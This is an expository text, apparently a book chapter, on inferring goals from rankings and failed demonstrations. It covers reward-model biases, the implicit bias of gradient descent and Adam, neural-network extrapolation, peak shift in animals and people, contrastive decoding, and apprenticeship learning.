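Fein and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts from already trained reward models. They found the average difference between the network's internal activity for long and short answers, then deleted the part of the activity that lay along it. In the oldest model, this lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 on a broad test set. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. The same approach failed for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong users also reduced agreement with right ones. Agreement is partly informative about quality, so deleting it removes some of the evidence.

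A correction can also shift the problem to another feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. At the highest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a multiple-choice test would not have shown the decline. Training without the penalty left both confidence and factual accuracy unchanged. Penalising length discourages expressions of doubt, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers.

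Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can reliably detect this kind of substitution, even if the researchers know the true reward of every answer. They hold the test answers, the learned reward and the correction fixed, and vary only the language model that training starts from. The test scores are then identical, but the outcome can be a real improvement, an improvement with a new bias, a new bias with no improvement, or an overcorrection that makes the model worse.

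They reviewed 30 published works on correcting these biases and found none with enough evidence to distinguish a clean success from the other outcomes. Twelve reported better results after optimisation but did not measure whether other incidental features changed. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers would have to optimise against both the original and the corrected reward and compare the answers for quality and for features such as length, confidence and agreement. They could still miss a shift towards a feature they had not thought to measure.

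## Which extrapolation a learning system picks

Training on comparisons produces a single reward function even when many would fit them equally well, as happened with T-REX in Breakout. The training algorithm, the network's design, its earlier training and any preference built in by the researchers can all influence which function results.

### The weights that gradient descent settles on

When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the effect of the training algorithm can be calculated. Let d be the feature counts of the preferred attempt minus those of the other one. The Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is then

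log(1 + e^−(w·d)),

which is also the loss used in logistic regression. If some weights rank every pair correctly, doubling them lowers the loss further, and so does doubling them again. Training therefore has no natural end. The weights keep growing, but their direction settles down.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out which direction that is. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It ends up pointing the same way as the shortest weights for which

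w·d ≥ 1 for every pair.

These weights have the largest *margin*, meaning that among all weights of the same length, they make the smallest gap between a preferred and a rejected attempt as wide as possible. A pair's influence on training shrinks exponentially as its gap grows, so late in training only the pairs with the smallest gaps still move the weights. Ng and Russell chose a similar rule for inverse reinforcement learning, but here it follows from the algorithm.

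Over the gardener's first three harvests, the amounts of tomatoes and mint change by (1, 1) each time, which gives the condition w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1. The shortest weight vector that meets it is (0.5, 0.5), so gradient descent gives the two crops equal weight. The fourth harvest, (4, 3), adds the difference (1, 0) and the condition w₁ ≥ 1. The shortest weight vector that meets both conditions is (1, 0), which gives mint zero weight.

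The last comparison showed only that tomatoes have positive value. The judge never indicated that mint was worthless, and weights of (1, 3) fit all four harvests as well as (1, 0) does. Gradient descent gives mint no weight because tomatoes alone can explain every comparison, and a weight on mint would make the weight vector longer without widening the smallest gap. The choice of weights changes what a machine would aim for, because (1, 0) makes the possible harvest A = (5, 2) the best of the three candidates and B = (2, 5) the worst, while (1, 3) reverses them.

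Training approaches this limit very slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that, for most records, the error in the direction shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, and that in rare cases it shrinks more slowly. The gardener's record is one of these rare cases. Starting from zero, with a learning rate of 1 and comparisons between neighbouring harvests only, the weights are about (10, 2.8) after 20,000 steps. The weight on mint would take roughly 10¹⁹ steps to fall to a tenth of the weight on tomatoes. But A overtakes C = (4, 4) after about 20 steps, so the machine's choice changes long before the weight on mint becomes negligible.

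Gradient descent gives an even stranger result on the climbing path. Each improvement added one unit of distance and two or three of effort, and the shortest weight vector that fits is 0.2 for distance and 0.4 for effort, so the walker appears to enjoy effort. If the observer rules that out in advance, the largest-margin weights give effort zero weight, and the machine walks for ever. When the weights start at zero, every training step adds a positive multiple of an observed difference to them. A feature that rose in every improvement can therefore never get a negative weight, however much the learner disliked it.

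### A change of units or optimiser

The largest-margin weights also depend on the units. If the observer weighs the mint in half-kilos, the first three harvests differ by (1, 2), and the shortest weights are 0.2 per kilo of tomatoes and 0.4 per half-kilo of mint, or 0.8 per kilo. A kilo of mint is now worth four times as much as a kilo of tomatoes, although the garden and the ranking have not changed.

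Most neural networks are trained with Adam, an algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that full-batch Adam, which uses all the comparisons at every step, tends towards the largest margin for a given size of the largest single weight, instead of for a given overall length. For the gardener's four harvests, all the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 1) tie under this rule. An idealised Adam that starts at zero would end at (1, 1), because no comparison pushes either weight down and both would rise by the same amount at each step.

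| Training | Value of a kilo of tomatoes and of mint | A = (5, 2) | B = (2, 5) | C = (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, three harvests | 0.5 and 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | **4** |
| The same, mint in half-kilos | 0.2 and 0.8 | 2.6 | **4.4** | 4 |
| Gradient descent, four harvests | 1 and 0 | **5** | 2 | 4 |
| Idealised Adam, four harvests | 1 and 1 | 7 | 7 | **8** |

In practice, Adam includes a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, show that when ε is small enough, full-batch Adam first comes close to its own largest-margin solution and only much later moves towards the one that gradient descent would find. If the step size falls in proportion to 1/√t, the updates start to resemble those of gradient descent after a number of steps that grows like the square of ln(1/ε).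 When the two solutions differ, moving substantially towards the second takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε. The goal the learner favours can therefore change after it has fitted the ranking perfectly.

The number of comparisons in each training step also affects which extrapolation the system picks. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) constructs datasets on which Adam reaches the same solution as gradient descent when it processes one example at a time, but a different solution when it processes them all together. On other datasets, processing one example at a time can lead Adam to a third solution, which depends on the data.

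Deep networks show a similar preference for large margins. *Position* (2026) describes how Lyu and Li extended the gradient-descent result to a class of deep networks in 2020 and observed margins growing during training on two standard image datasets. However, a deep network learns its own features as well as their weights, so the result does not predict which of the gardener's crops the network would ignore.

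### Straight lines and constants

The design of a network limits how its output can change outside the data. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. The graph of such a network's output is made of flat pieces joined at creases, and each outermost piece extends forever.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the output of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line along any direction away from the origin. The error in the slope shrinks like 1/t at distance t. The proof covers extremely wide networks trained to match known values, not networks trained to fit comparisons. In experiments with networks of various sizes, a straight line accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in the output outside the training range.

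On the climbing path, suppose each unit of effort reduces the return by 0.1, and a ReLU network learns the returns for stopping at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 0.9, 1.7 and 2.4. If it continues the last slope, it predicts 7.3 for position 10 and 14.3 for position 20, where the true returns are 4.5 and −1. The network cannot continue the curve, because it represents a curve only by changing slope where there are data.

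A straight continuation is correct if the true function is straight, but a network still needs varied enough data to learn it. Xu and colleagues prove that a wide ReLU network recovers a linear function if its training data cover every direction from the origin. Their networks extrapolated badly when one input never varied or when some inputs were always positive. The gardener's harvests do not meet this condition, because they cannot be negative and lie almost on a single line. Xu and colleagues relate the condition to incidental correlates, using the example of a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Such a collection lacks some combinations of features, and the network's output for those combinations may be wrong.

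Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) extend these results to other kinds of unit in *Exactness at Inference*. They trained networks to compute x² for values of x between −3 and 3, then tested them outside that range. The output of a network of sigmoid units, which have upper and lower limits, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A GELU unit, a kind common in language models, goes flat on one side and rises on the other, but the outputs of 14 of 15 trained GELU networks grew without limit on both sides, because some of their units rose to the left and others to the right. At x = 200, one of these networks gave about 1,100, when the right answer is 40,000.

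According to Rocha and colleagues, a network extrapolates correctly only if it can represent the true function exactly and the data rule out the other functions it can represent. A ReLU network can represent |x| exactly, and it extrapolates correctly if the training data include the point where the function turns. Suppose the walker wants to reach position 4, so the reward rises steadily up to that point and falls steadily after it. A ReLU network could represent this reward exactly, but it would still miss the turn because every attempt in the record ended before position 4.

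Other networks become less responsive as their inputs become less familiar. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets, then tested them on increasingly unfamiliar images and text. The predictions tended to move towards a constant, usually close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on biases, fixed numbers that the network adds at each layer whatever the input.

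Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two findings. Networks typically predict straight-line growth when they have few inputs, an unlimited output and no *normalisation*, a step that keeps a network's internal signals within a fixed range. They typically predict a constant when they have many inputs and some limit on their signals or outputs. A reward network for the climbing path with position as its only input would be in the first group. Reward models for language are closer to the second, because normalisation usually keeps their final score from growing indefinitely, even though the score has no explicit limit.

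It is less clear which constant a reward model would fall back on. Kang and colleagues used other losses, and under the Bradley-Terry loss all constants are equally good. A constant lower than the reward for the best attempts would encourage a machine to stay close to them, while a higher one would encourage unfamiliar behaviour. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including *adversarial* inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network. A machine that searches for the highest reward may come across similar exceptions, so a tendency that holds for typical unfamiliar inputs gives limited protection.

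### What a reward model inherits

A reward model for language usually starts as a language model that has learned from a large amount of text. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much this *pretraining* affects the rewards. They pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then trained each copy five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models per size.

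On test comparisons from the same source as the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4 percent on summaries and 69.2 percent on helpful answers, with standard deviations below one percentage point. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 new answers, they disagreed more than half the time at every size.

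The scores suggest that the disagreement about the winner was more serious than a choice among nearly tied answers. The answers a reward model scored highest got noticeably lower scores from models with different pretraining than from models that shared its pretraining. Training a language model to earn more reward widened the disagreement. All the reward models were trained on the same preference data, so the random seeds alone led to different extrapolations.

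Larger differences between base models leave a recognisable pattern in the reward models built on them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares how ten leading reward models, built on either the Llama or Gemma family of language models, score different answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those based on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love". In one pair that the same developer had trained on the same data, the Llama model's highest-scoring answer was "Freedom" and the Gemma model's was "Love".

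The base models had the same leanings before any reward training. Christian and colleagues treated the difference between two language models as a reward, as DPO does, by comparing the probabilities the models give each answer. In all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

They then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Reducing it substantially took about 100,000 comparisons, and that many did not remove a similar gap between either of them and Qwen, a third family. These tests mostly use single words and two broad kinds of value, so they do not measure how often the leanings change the choice between two full answers. But they do show that a value difference that did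 not come from the human judges can remain after tens of thousands of their judgments.

One reason may be how the training signal is divided among comparisons. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Each comparison moves the weights in the direction of the difference between the two answers' lists. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) points out that the update is weaker when the base model represents the two answers in nearly the same way, even if the reward model ranks them wrongly. Pretraining therefore affects which distinctions the reward model learns quickly, as well as the values it starts with.

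### Simple goals and mistaken people

An observer can also deliberately choose the simplest goal that fits. This seems sensible in Breakout, because a reward that peaks at 32, the best recorded score, needs an extra rule and an extra number. But if people make mistakes, the observer has to explain their behaviour with both a goal and a way of pursuing it, and the simplest combination may be a bad one.

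Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the way a person pursues a goal a *planner*. A planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, mistakes included. They suppose that an observer knows a person's policy perfectly and only has to split it into a planner and a reward function. Any reward function fits, because some planner turns it into exactly that policy. Without further assumptions, whatever the observer does for the person could be at least half as bad as the worst possible choice.

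Simplicity would normally help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They then describe three absurd explanations that need very little beyond a description of the policy itself:

- The person wants nothing and follows the policy regardless.
- The person wants only to follow the policy, and does so perfectly.
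- The person wants never to follow the policy, and fails every time.

They argue that a reasonable explanation is longer because it has to separate errors from preferences. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect for chocolate and for wine and classify it as a mistake, while classifying a taste for better chocolate as a preference.

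This part of the argument is weaker than the mathematics around it, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. The absurd explanations all contain a complete description of what the person does. The shortest such description might include what the person wants and how they pursue it. If so, each absurd explanation would contain the reasonable one and be slightly longer. The complexity of the reasonable explanation does not show that a simpler one exists.

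Another of their results does not depend on this conjecture. If the sign of the reward is reversed, and the planner reverses it again before acting, the behaviour is identical and the program is only a few symbols longer. Under this explanation, the person wants the opposite of everything they seemed to want and is consistently terrible at getting it. Even if the right explanation is simpler than its opposite, the difference is tiny and depends on the programming language.

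Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, because behaviour alone cannot supply them. A follow-up post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that these assumptions can be much simpler than the goals they reveal. Its example is a short program that searches an agent's code for one part that scores histories and another that chooses actions using those scores. If the program finds both, it reports the first as the agent's reward, however complicated that part is. The program would find nothing in people, because human brains have no such labelled parts.

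Researchers usually make an assumption about how a system plans. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates language models' preferences from their choices in games while allowing for errors. It calculates the value of each choice as if the model would play perfectly in the remaining rounds, and acknowledges that different assumptions about planning can change this value even when the preferences stay the same.

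A known ranking weakens the argument considerably. If the judge ranks better attempts higher, the ranking rules out a reward of zero everywhere. It also rules out the reward with its sign reversed, which would reverse the order. But the ranking still allows a version of the idea that the person wants only to do what they already do. On the climbing path, a reward for ending as close as possible to position 3 gives the three attempts −2, −1 and 0. This reward fits the ranking, and a machine that optimised it would copy the best attempt.

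The ranking helps only because the observer assumes that the judge listed the attempts from worst to best. A judge with the opposite goal who listed them backwards would produce the same ranking. This assumption is also normative, but it is safe if the observer asked for that order and the judge understood. If the ranking comes from dates, the observer has to assume instead that the learner was getting better.

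The judge's standard is harder to establish. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares judges who rank attempts by the rewards collected with judges who rank them by regret. In its example, a safe action earns 0, while a gamble has equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. A judge who uses rewards always ranks a lost gamble below the safe action, but a judge who uses regret ranks it higher if the prize is more than 10, because gambling was the right decision. An observer who mistakes one kind of judge for the other can infer the wrong goal even from a ranking that contains no errors.

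### When a habit is a good guide

A learning system's preference for one extrapolation is worth trusting if there is a separate reason to expect goals of that kind. Video-game scores usually follow short rules that add points for each success, so it was reasonable to expect that breaking more bricks in Breakout would keep earning points. Nobody designed the gardener's wishes to follow a short rule, and a freezer that holds only 4 kilos of tomatoes would be enough to make each extra kilo matter less to the gardener.

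When the right form is known, a small record can be enough to answer questions far from the data. Rocha and colleagues tested this on a wave pattern that varies with distance from a centre. A model that had recovered the exact rule could answer with certainty 56.3 percent of the test questions far from the data, and could identify which ones. Groups of neural networks gave confident wrong answers to those questions.

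Without such knowledge, an observer can at least repeat the training with something irrelevant changed. Weighing the mint in half-kilos cannot affect what the gardener wants, so if it changes which harvest looks best, the original answer came from the learning system. The observer can test the random seed and the optimiser in the same way. An answer that stays the same may still be wrong, because the systems can share a bias. Eisenstein and colleagues found that all their reward models for helpful answers encouraged the same formulaic style. Similarly, a hundred ReLU networks would all continue the climbing path in a straight line.

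Pretraining is the hardest source to judge because it contains real information about people. A language model trained on gardening books has probably learned that mint takes over a bed, which is a good reason to doubt that the gardener wants more of it, even though this isn't in the ranking. The leanings of Llama and Gemma may also reflect information in their training texts about what people value. But when the two families draw opposite conclusions from the same comparisons, they can't both be right about the people who made those comparisons, and the direct way to find out is to ask those people.

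## An open-ended trend or a target that can be overshot

A ranking can fit both goals with a stopping point and goals that reward going further without end. Suppose the walker's attempts end at positions 1, 2 and 3 as before, and the return depends only on where an attempt ends. The table shows three reward functions that rank these attempts in the observed order.

| Attempt ends at | x | −\|x − 4\| | −(x − 10)² |
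|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −3 | −81 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | −64 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | −49 |
| 5 | 5 | −1 | −25 |
| 10 | 10 | −6 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | −16 | −100 |

A machine maximizing x would keep increasing x forever. If it were maximizing −|x − 4|, it would stop at 4, and if it were maximizing −(x − 10)², it would stop at 10.

More attempts do not help the observer distinguish the three functions while the learner stays short of 4. Attempts that end at 3.5, 3.9 and 3.99 get steadily higher returns under all three functions, so even a thousand of them would not rule any out. The feeding robot's reward network had the same problem with a spoon that approached the mouth from the front.

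One attempt at 5 would help a great deal. If the judge ranks it below the attempt at 3, the goal cannot be x or −(x − 10)², since both give 5 the higher return (−25 against −49 for the second). The function −|x − 4| scores the two attempts equally, so it remains possible if the judge was breaking a tie. If the judge really prefers 3, and overshooting is penalised as much as falling short, the target must be below 4, perhaps at 3.9. It must also be above 2.5, because the judge prefers 3 to 2. If the penalties can differ, the target could be anywhere between 2 and 5.

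If the judge instead prefers 5 to 3, both x and the target at 10 remain possible. If longer attempts kept winning, that would rule out nearer targets but could never prove that there is no target. If the judge preferred a shorter attempt to a longer one even once, that would show there is a limit, as long as the judge is right and the longer attempt was not worse in some other way.

### When improvement slows

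Progress can slow because the learner is nearing a target, reaching a physical limit, or reaching the limit of what the measure can record. Suppose a walker's attempts end at 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75. Each one halves the remaining distance to 4, so 4 looks like the goal. But the same record could come from a walker who wants to get as far as possible and tires near 4, or from one who is heading for 10 but is tracked by a sensor whose readings level off near 4. A count of a pianist's wrong notes has the same limitation as the sensor, because it cannot fall below zero however much the playing improves.

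Grollman and Billard (2012), in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, describe a similar ambiguity in people's failed attempts to show a robot a task. If many attempts are similar, the person may believe success is close, or may have already tried everything in that area, in which case the robot should look elsewhere.

Small variations between attempts can help distinguish a target from an open-ended trend. A walker who aims for 4 will sometimes end at 4.2 by accident, and the judge will rank that attempt below one that ended at 4. A long jumper's distances also vary, but the longest jump is still the best. The variation therefore helps only if someone judges the attempts that went furthest.

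### Diminishing returns

A ranking gives only the order of the returns, so it cannot show whether each gain is smaller than the one before. The returns at positions 1, 2 and 3 could be the square roots of the positions, in which case the gains shrink, or the squares, in which case they grow.

Suppose the judge also estimates how much better each attempt was. Under −(x − 10)², the gain from 1 to 2 is 17 and the gain from 2 to 3 is 15, whereas x and −|x − 4| both give gains of 1 at each step. These estimates could therefore distinguish a target at 10 from the other two goals, but not those two from each other, because −|x − 4| equals x − 4 up to position 4, and subtracting a constant leaves every gain unchanged.

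As on the climbing path, repeated noisy comparisons can provide the same information, but slowly. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with β at 0.1, the better attempt wins 84.6 percent of the time when the gain is 17 and 81.8 percent when it is 15. The judge would have to compare each pair about 1,400 times for the expected difference between these percentages to be twice its standard error.

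Even knowing the gains exactly would not settle where improvement stops. If they fall by 2 at each step, from 17 to 15 to 13, they reach zero around position 10 and then turn negative. If each gain is instead 15/17 of the one before, the next is about 13.2, and later gains keep shrinking without reaching zero. Only the first pattern has a target, yet the two are almost identical one step past the frontier.

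### Learning from failed attempts

People can infer a target that they have never seen anyone reach. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested 40 children aged 18 months with five objects made for the experiment, including a dumbbell that came apart with a firm pull and a loop that fitted over a prong. Ten children watched an adult complete the intended action with each object three times. Another ten watched the adult try and fail three times, without any words or facial expressions of failure. Ten more saw the adult handle the objects in other ways, and the last ten saw no demonstration.

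| What the children saw | Intended actions completed, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Completed actions | 38 |
| Failed attempts | 40 |
| Other handling | 10 |
| No demonstration | 12 |

The children who saw only failures needed little trial and error. They took 5.1 seconds on average to complete an action, compared with 4.0 for those who had seen it done, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also did not copy the failures, although children of this age do copy arbitrary movements. Nine of the ten children who saw the adult handle the objects in other ways reproduced at least one of those movements.

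Most of these failures were more informative than the walker's. When the adult tried to press a button with a stick, the stick landed to the left of it, then to the right, then too high. A goal such as "as far left as possible" could not explain all three misses. The dumbbell attempts came closest to approaching a goal from one side only, because the adult's hand slipped off each time before the toy came apart. Eight of the ten children then pulled it apart, compared with six of the 20 in the control groups. But pulling on a dumbbell made of two pieces has an obvious endpoint, unlike walking along an open path.

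The children also relied on an assumption about who was acting. In a second experiment with 60 children, half watched a person fail to pull the dumbbell apart and half watched mechanical pincers make closely matched movements. Sixty percent of the children who watched the person then pulled it apart, compared with 10 percent of those who watched the pincers.

Grollman and Billard (2011) gave robots a similar problem in *Donut as I do*. Their fuller account from 2012 describes two tasks, and for each the robot started from two failed human attempts. In one, the robot had to flip a foam block so that it stood on end. The block fell back with too little momentum and toppled over with too much. In the other, the robot had to launch a ball into a basket.

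The method avoids repeating what the person did but searches nearby. If μ is the velocity that the person's attempts suggest at some moment, the robot prefers velocities v for which

D(v) = 2 · N(v; wide) − N(v; narrow)

is high. Both terms are bell curves centred on μ. Subtracting the narrow curve leaves a dip at μ with a peak on each side, which is why Grollman and Billard call it a donut. The peaks lie further apart where the person's attempts varied more.

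Without any reward or comparison between attempts, the robot succeeded after an average of 4.2 tries with the block and 6.7 with the ball. People had needed 5.2 and 3.5 tries, respectively. According to Brown and colleagues, the 2011 method required someone to sort the failures into overshoots and undershoots, but the 2012 version does not.

Both tasks had only one direction of movement, so the robot could err only by going too fast or too slow. Grollman and Billard had much less success when a task had up to four adjustable numbers, as in a simulated game of minigolf. Searching around the person's last attempt worked best overall. On one difficult task, that took between 45 and 64,756 tries, depending on whose attempts the search started from. In a follow-up, *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, Rai, de Chambrier and Billard taught a robot to play ping-pong from failed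 attempts. It learned faster than with a random strategy, but a random strategy is easier to beat than a search around the last attempt.

### Responding beyond the trained example

Animals and people do not always settle on a target when they learn from examples that lie on a scale. A pigeon that gets food for pecking at a light of one colour later pecks most at that colour. If it also learns that a slightly different colour brings no food, its strongest response often moves past the rewarded colour, away from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this *peak shift*.

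In a classic explanation from 1937, Kenneth Spence proposed that the animal learns to respond around the rewarded example and to hold back around the unrewarded one. Suppose the rewarded example is at position 3 and the unrewarded one at 2, and each produces a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, with the curve for holding back half as high. Subtracting that curve from the other gives the strongest response at about 3.3 and almost none at 6. Lee and Livesey (2018) write in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* that animals usually show this decline too, so a pigeon will usually follow the trend only a short way past the examples it knows.

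A learner may follow the trend further when the scale measures size or intensity. In *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, rats trained with a 50 cm panel responded more strongly to a 100 cm one.

People given the same evidence can disagree about whether it shows a trend or a target. Lee, Hayes and Lovibond (2018), in *Peak Shift and Rules in Human Generalization*, taught people that one blue-green colour often preceded an event and a similar colour never did. The average response peaked slightly past the first colour, as it does in pigeons, but this average combined two patterns. Some people reported a rule such as "the greener, the more likely", and their responses kept rising to the end of the scale. Others judged by similarity to the trained colour, and their responses peaked there.

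The choice can also depend on what happens after training. Lee and Livesey taught people to sort patterns of coloured circles into two categories. In the test, people who could apply their rule to every pattern sorted the most extreme patterns best, while those who could apply it to only half showed a peak shift.

The target is much clearer when there are unrewarded examples on both sides of the rewarded one. Alcalá, Lee and Urcelay (2026), in *When time matters*, trained people with one colour that usually preceded a lightning bolt and two that never did, one greener and one bluer. Neither "the greener, the better" nor "the bluer, the better" fits this training. Among those who had learned the task, the average response peaked at the trained colour and fell away on both sides. These people and animals were learning what predicts an outcome, not what someone else wants, but they faced the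 same choice between an open-ended trend and a target that can be overshot.

### From a weak language model to a stronger one

Language models provide a case in which researchers can calculate how far an extrapolation goes. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a *logit*, and turns the scores into probabilities. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, improved a large model's text by comparing its scores with those of a small one, without any further training. If the large model is the expert and the small one the amateur, the new score for each word is

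L_expert − L_amateur / T,

where T is a number that the user chooses.

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding by Extrapolating the Probabilities*, showed that this amounts to drawing a straight line. If T is above 1 and each word's logit changes in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, the new scores are those of an imaginary larger model, multiplied by 1 − 1/T. The imaginary model's size is

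(size of expert)^(T/(T−1)) / (size of amateur)^(1/(T−1)).

If the expert has 6.9 billion parameters and the amateur has 70 million, the imaginary model has about 680 billion when T is 2 and 32 billion when T is 4. Its size grows without limit as T approaches 1, so T sets how far the method goes past the best model available.

Extending the trend from a weaker model to a stronger one can overshoot the right answer. Chang and colleagues give the example of a question whose clues point to bees. Both models favour "bees", but only the expert also gives "invertebrates" a substantial probability. Suppose the amateur's logits for the two words are 9 and 4 and the expert's are 10 and 8.5. With T = 2, contrastive decoding gives "bees" a score of 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 and "invertebrates" a score of 8.5 − 2 = 6.5. Although both models favour "bees", the worse answer scores higher because its logit rose more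 from the amateur to the expert.

Users of contrastive decoding normally limit the damage by considering only words that the expert finds plausible. The rule, as *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) gives it, keeps a word only if

p_expert(word) ≥ α × p_expert(most likely word).

In the example, the expert assigns "invertebrates" about 22 percent of the probability it assigns "bees", so an α of 0.1 would not remove "invertebrates". A much higher α would remove it but also make the text less varied.

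Chang and colleagues' alternative, *asymptotic probability decoding*, estimates where each word's probability will level off. It uses models of intermediate size as well and fits the curve

p(s) = p∞ + a · e^(−b(s − d)),

where s is the logarithm of model size, p∞ is the limit, and a, b and d are positive numbers fitted for each word. The curve is flat for sizes below d. It falls towards its limit, so for a word whose probability rises, the method fits the probability of *not* choosing the word. If three evenly spaced models give a word probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, the gains are halving, so the limit is 0.6.

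Because running every model for every word would be slow, Chang and colleagues retrained the amateur so that using its scores in the contrastive formula would give approximately these limits. The method is then no slower to use than contrastive decoding. The table compares the methods by *perplexity* on the correct answers, where lower is better. A model that gave every correct answer a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

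| Test | 6.9-billion model | With contrastive decoding | With asymptotic decoding | 12-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 2.264 | 2.237 | 2.132 | 2.188 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.380 | 6.176 | 5.882 | 8.140 |
| QASC, with relevant facts | 5.702 | 5.693 | 5.020 | 4.783 |
| QASC, question only | 8.127 | 7.741 | 7.766 | 7.612 |

The two QASC rows support Chang and colleagues' explanation. Linear extrapolation should do the most harm when answers are more obvious, and adding the relevant facts makes them so. Asymptotic decoding had a clear advantage with the facts and none without them.

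But estimating a limit may not explain all of the improvement. When Chang and colleagues fitted the curves directly for each question, without retraining the amateur, the results were close to those of the unmodified 6.9-billion-parameter model, so the retraining evidently contributed something that the fitted curves did not.

The improvement in open-ended writing was also uneven. In one comparison using OPT, another family of models, the share of names that did not appear on the relevant Wikipedia pages fell from 36.0 percent with contrastive decoding to 32.3 percent with asymptotic decoding. For the Pythia models in the table, it fell only from 40.9 to 40.0 percent. Severe repetition became more common in both families, rising from 2.5 to 5.2 percent of texts in OPT. Chang and colleagues are unsure whether the same curve would fit other models, especially those trained on human preferences.

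### Caps, short steps and deliberate overshoots

Capping the reward can keep a machine from following a trend too far. The function min(x, k) rises up to position k and stays level afterwards. With k = 3, the machine gains nothing by doing better than the learner. With k = 6, the reward keeps rising until 6, which is worse than 3 if the target is 4. Positions 6 and 20 also earn the same reward, so nothing makes the machine stop at 6 unless a second rule tells it to prefer the shorter walk. The ranking cannot show where more stops being better, so a cap is useful when the observer knows this from another source, as with the gardener whose freezer holds 4 kilos of tomatoes.

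The observer could instead let the machine go only a fixed distance past the frontier. Stopping at 4 improves on 3 under all three reward functions in the first table. But if the target is 3.2, position 4 is worse than 3, so even one step is somewhat risky. A short step keeps the loss small if the reward changes gradually, but it gives up most of the benefit when the goal is open-ended. Contrastive decoding controls this distance with T, and the best value varies from task to task. Chang and colleagues suspect that the straight-line assumption fails in some tasks, which then need a larger T and a shorter extrapolation.

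Of these remedies, only deliberately collecting overshoots adds evidence about the goal. This can be difficult, because a learner who struggles to reach 3 can't demonstrate 5. A machine may be able to, but a spoon that goes past the mouth can hurt someone, so the first overshoots should be done in simulation or with a dummy. The judge also has to recognise an overshoot, and a task with many adjustable quantities can be overshot in many directions.

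The size of the overshoot also matters. An attempt that ends at 20 is worse than one that ends at 3 whether the target is 4 or 10, so ranking it last would rule out x but leave both targets possible. An attempt that ends at 5 could distinguish the two targets, because it is clearly better than the one at 3 only if the target is 10.

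## Acting while several goals remain possible

A machine may have to act before anyone can collect the overshoots that would show where a goal stops. Instead of choosing one goal from the consistent set and optimising it, the machine can look for behaviour that is acceptable under many of them, as the harvest C = (4, 4) was for the gardener.

### Preparing for the worst goal

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed in 2004 that a machine should match an expert's feature counts. If it does, it earns the same return as the expert, whatever weights the reward gives the features. Syed and Schapire (2007) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that the machine's performance therefore stays close to the expert's even when the expert does badly.

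They treat the problem as a game instead. The machine chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent chooses the weights that make this policy look worst compared with the expert. The machine looks for the policy that achieves

v* = max over policies, min over weights, of w·(Φ_machine − Φ_expert).

The opponent's weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. The observer therefore has to know whether each feature is good or bad, and reverse the sign of the bad ones. The value v* is never negative, because for any fixed weights some policy does at least as well as the expert. Given enough examples, the machine's return is at least the expert's return plus v*, minus a small error.

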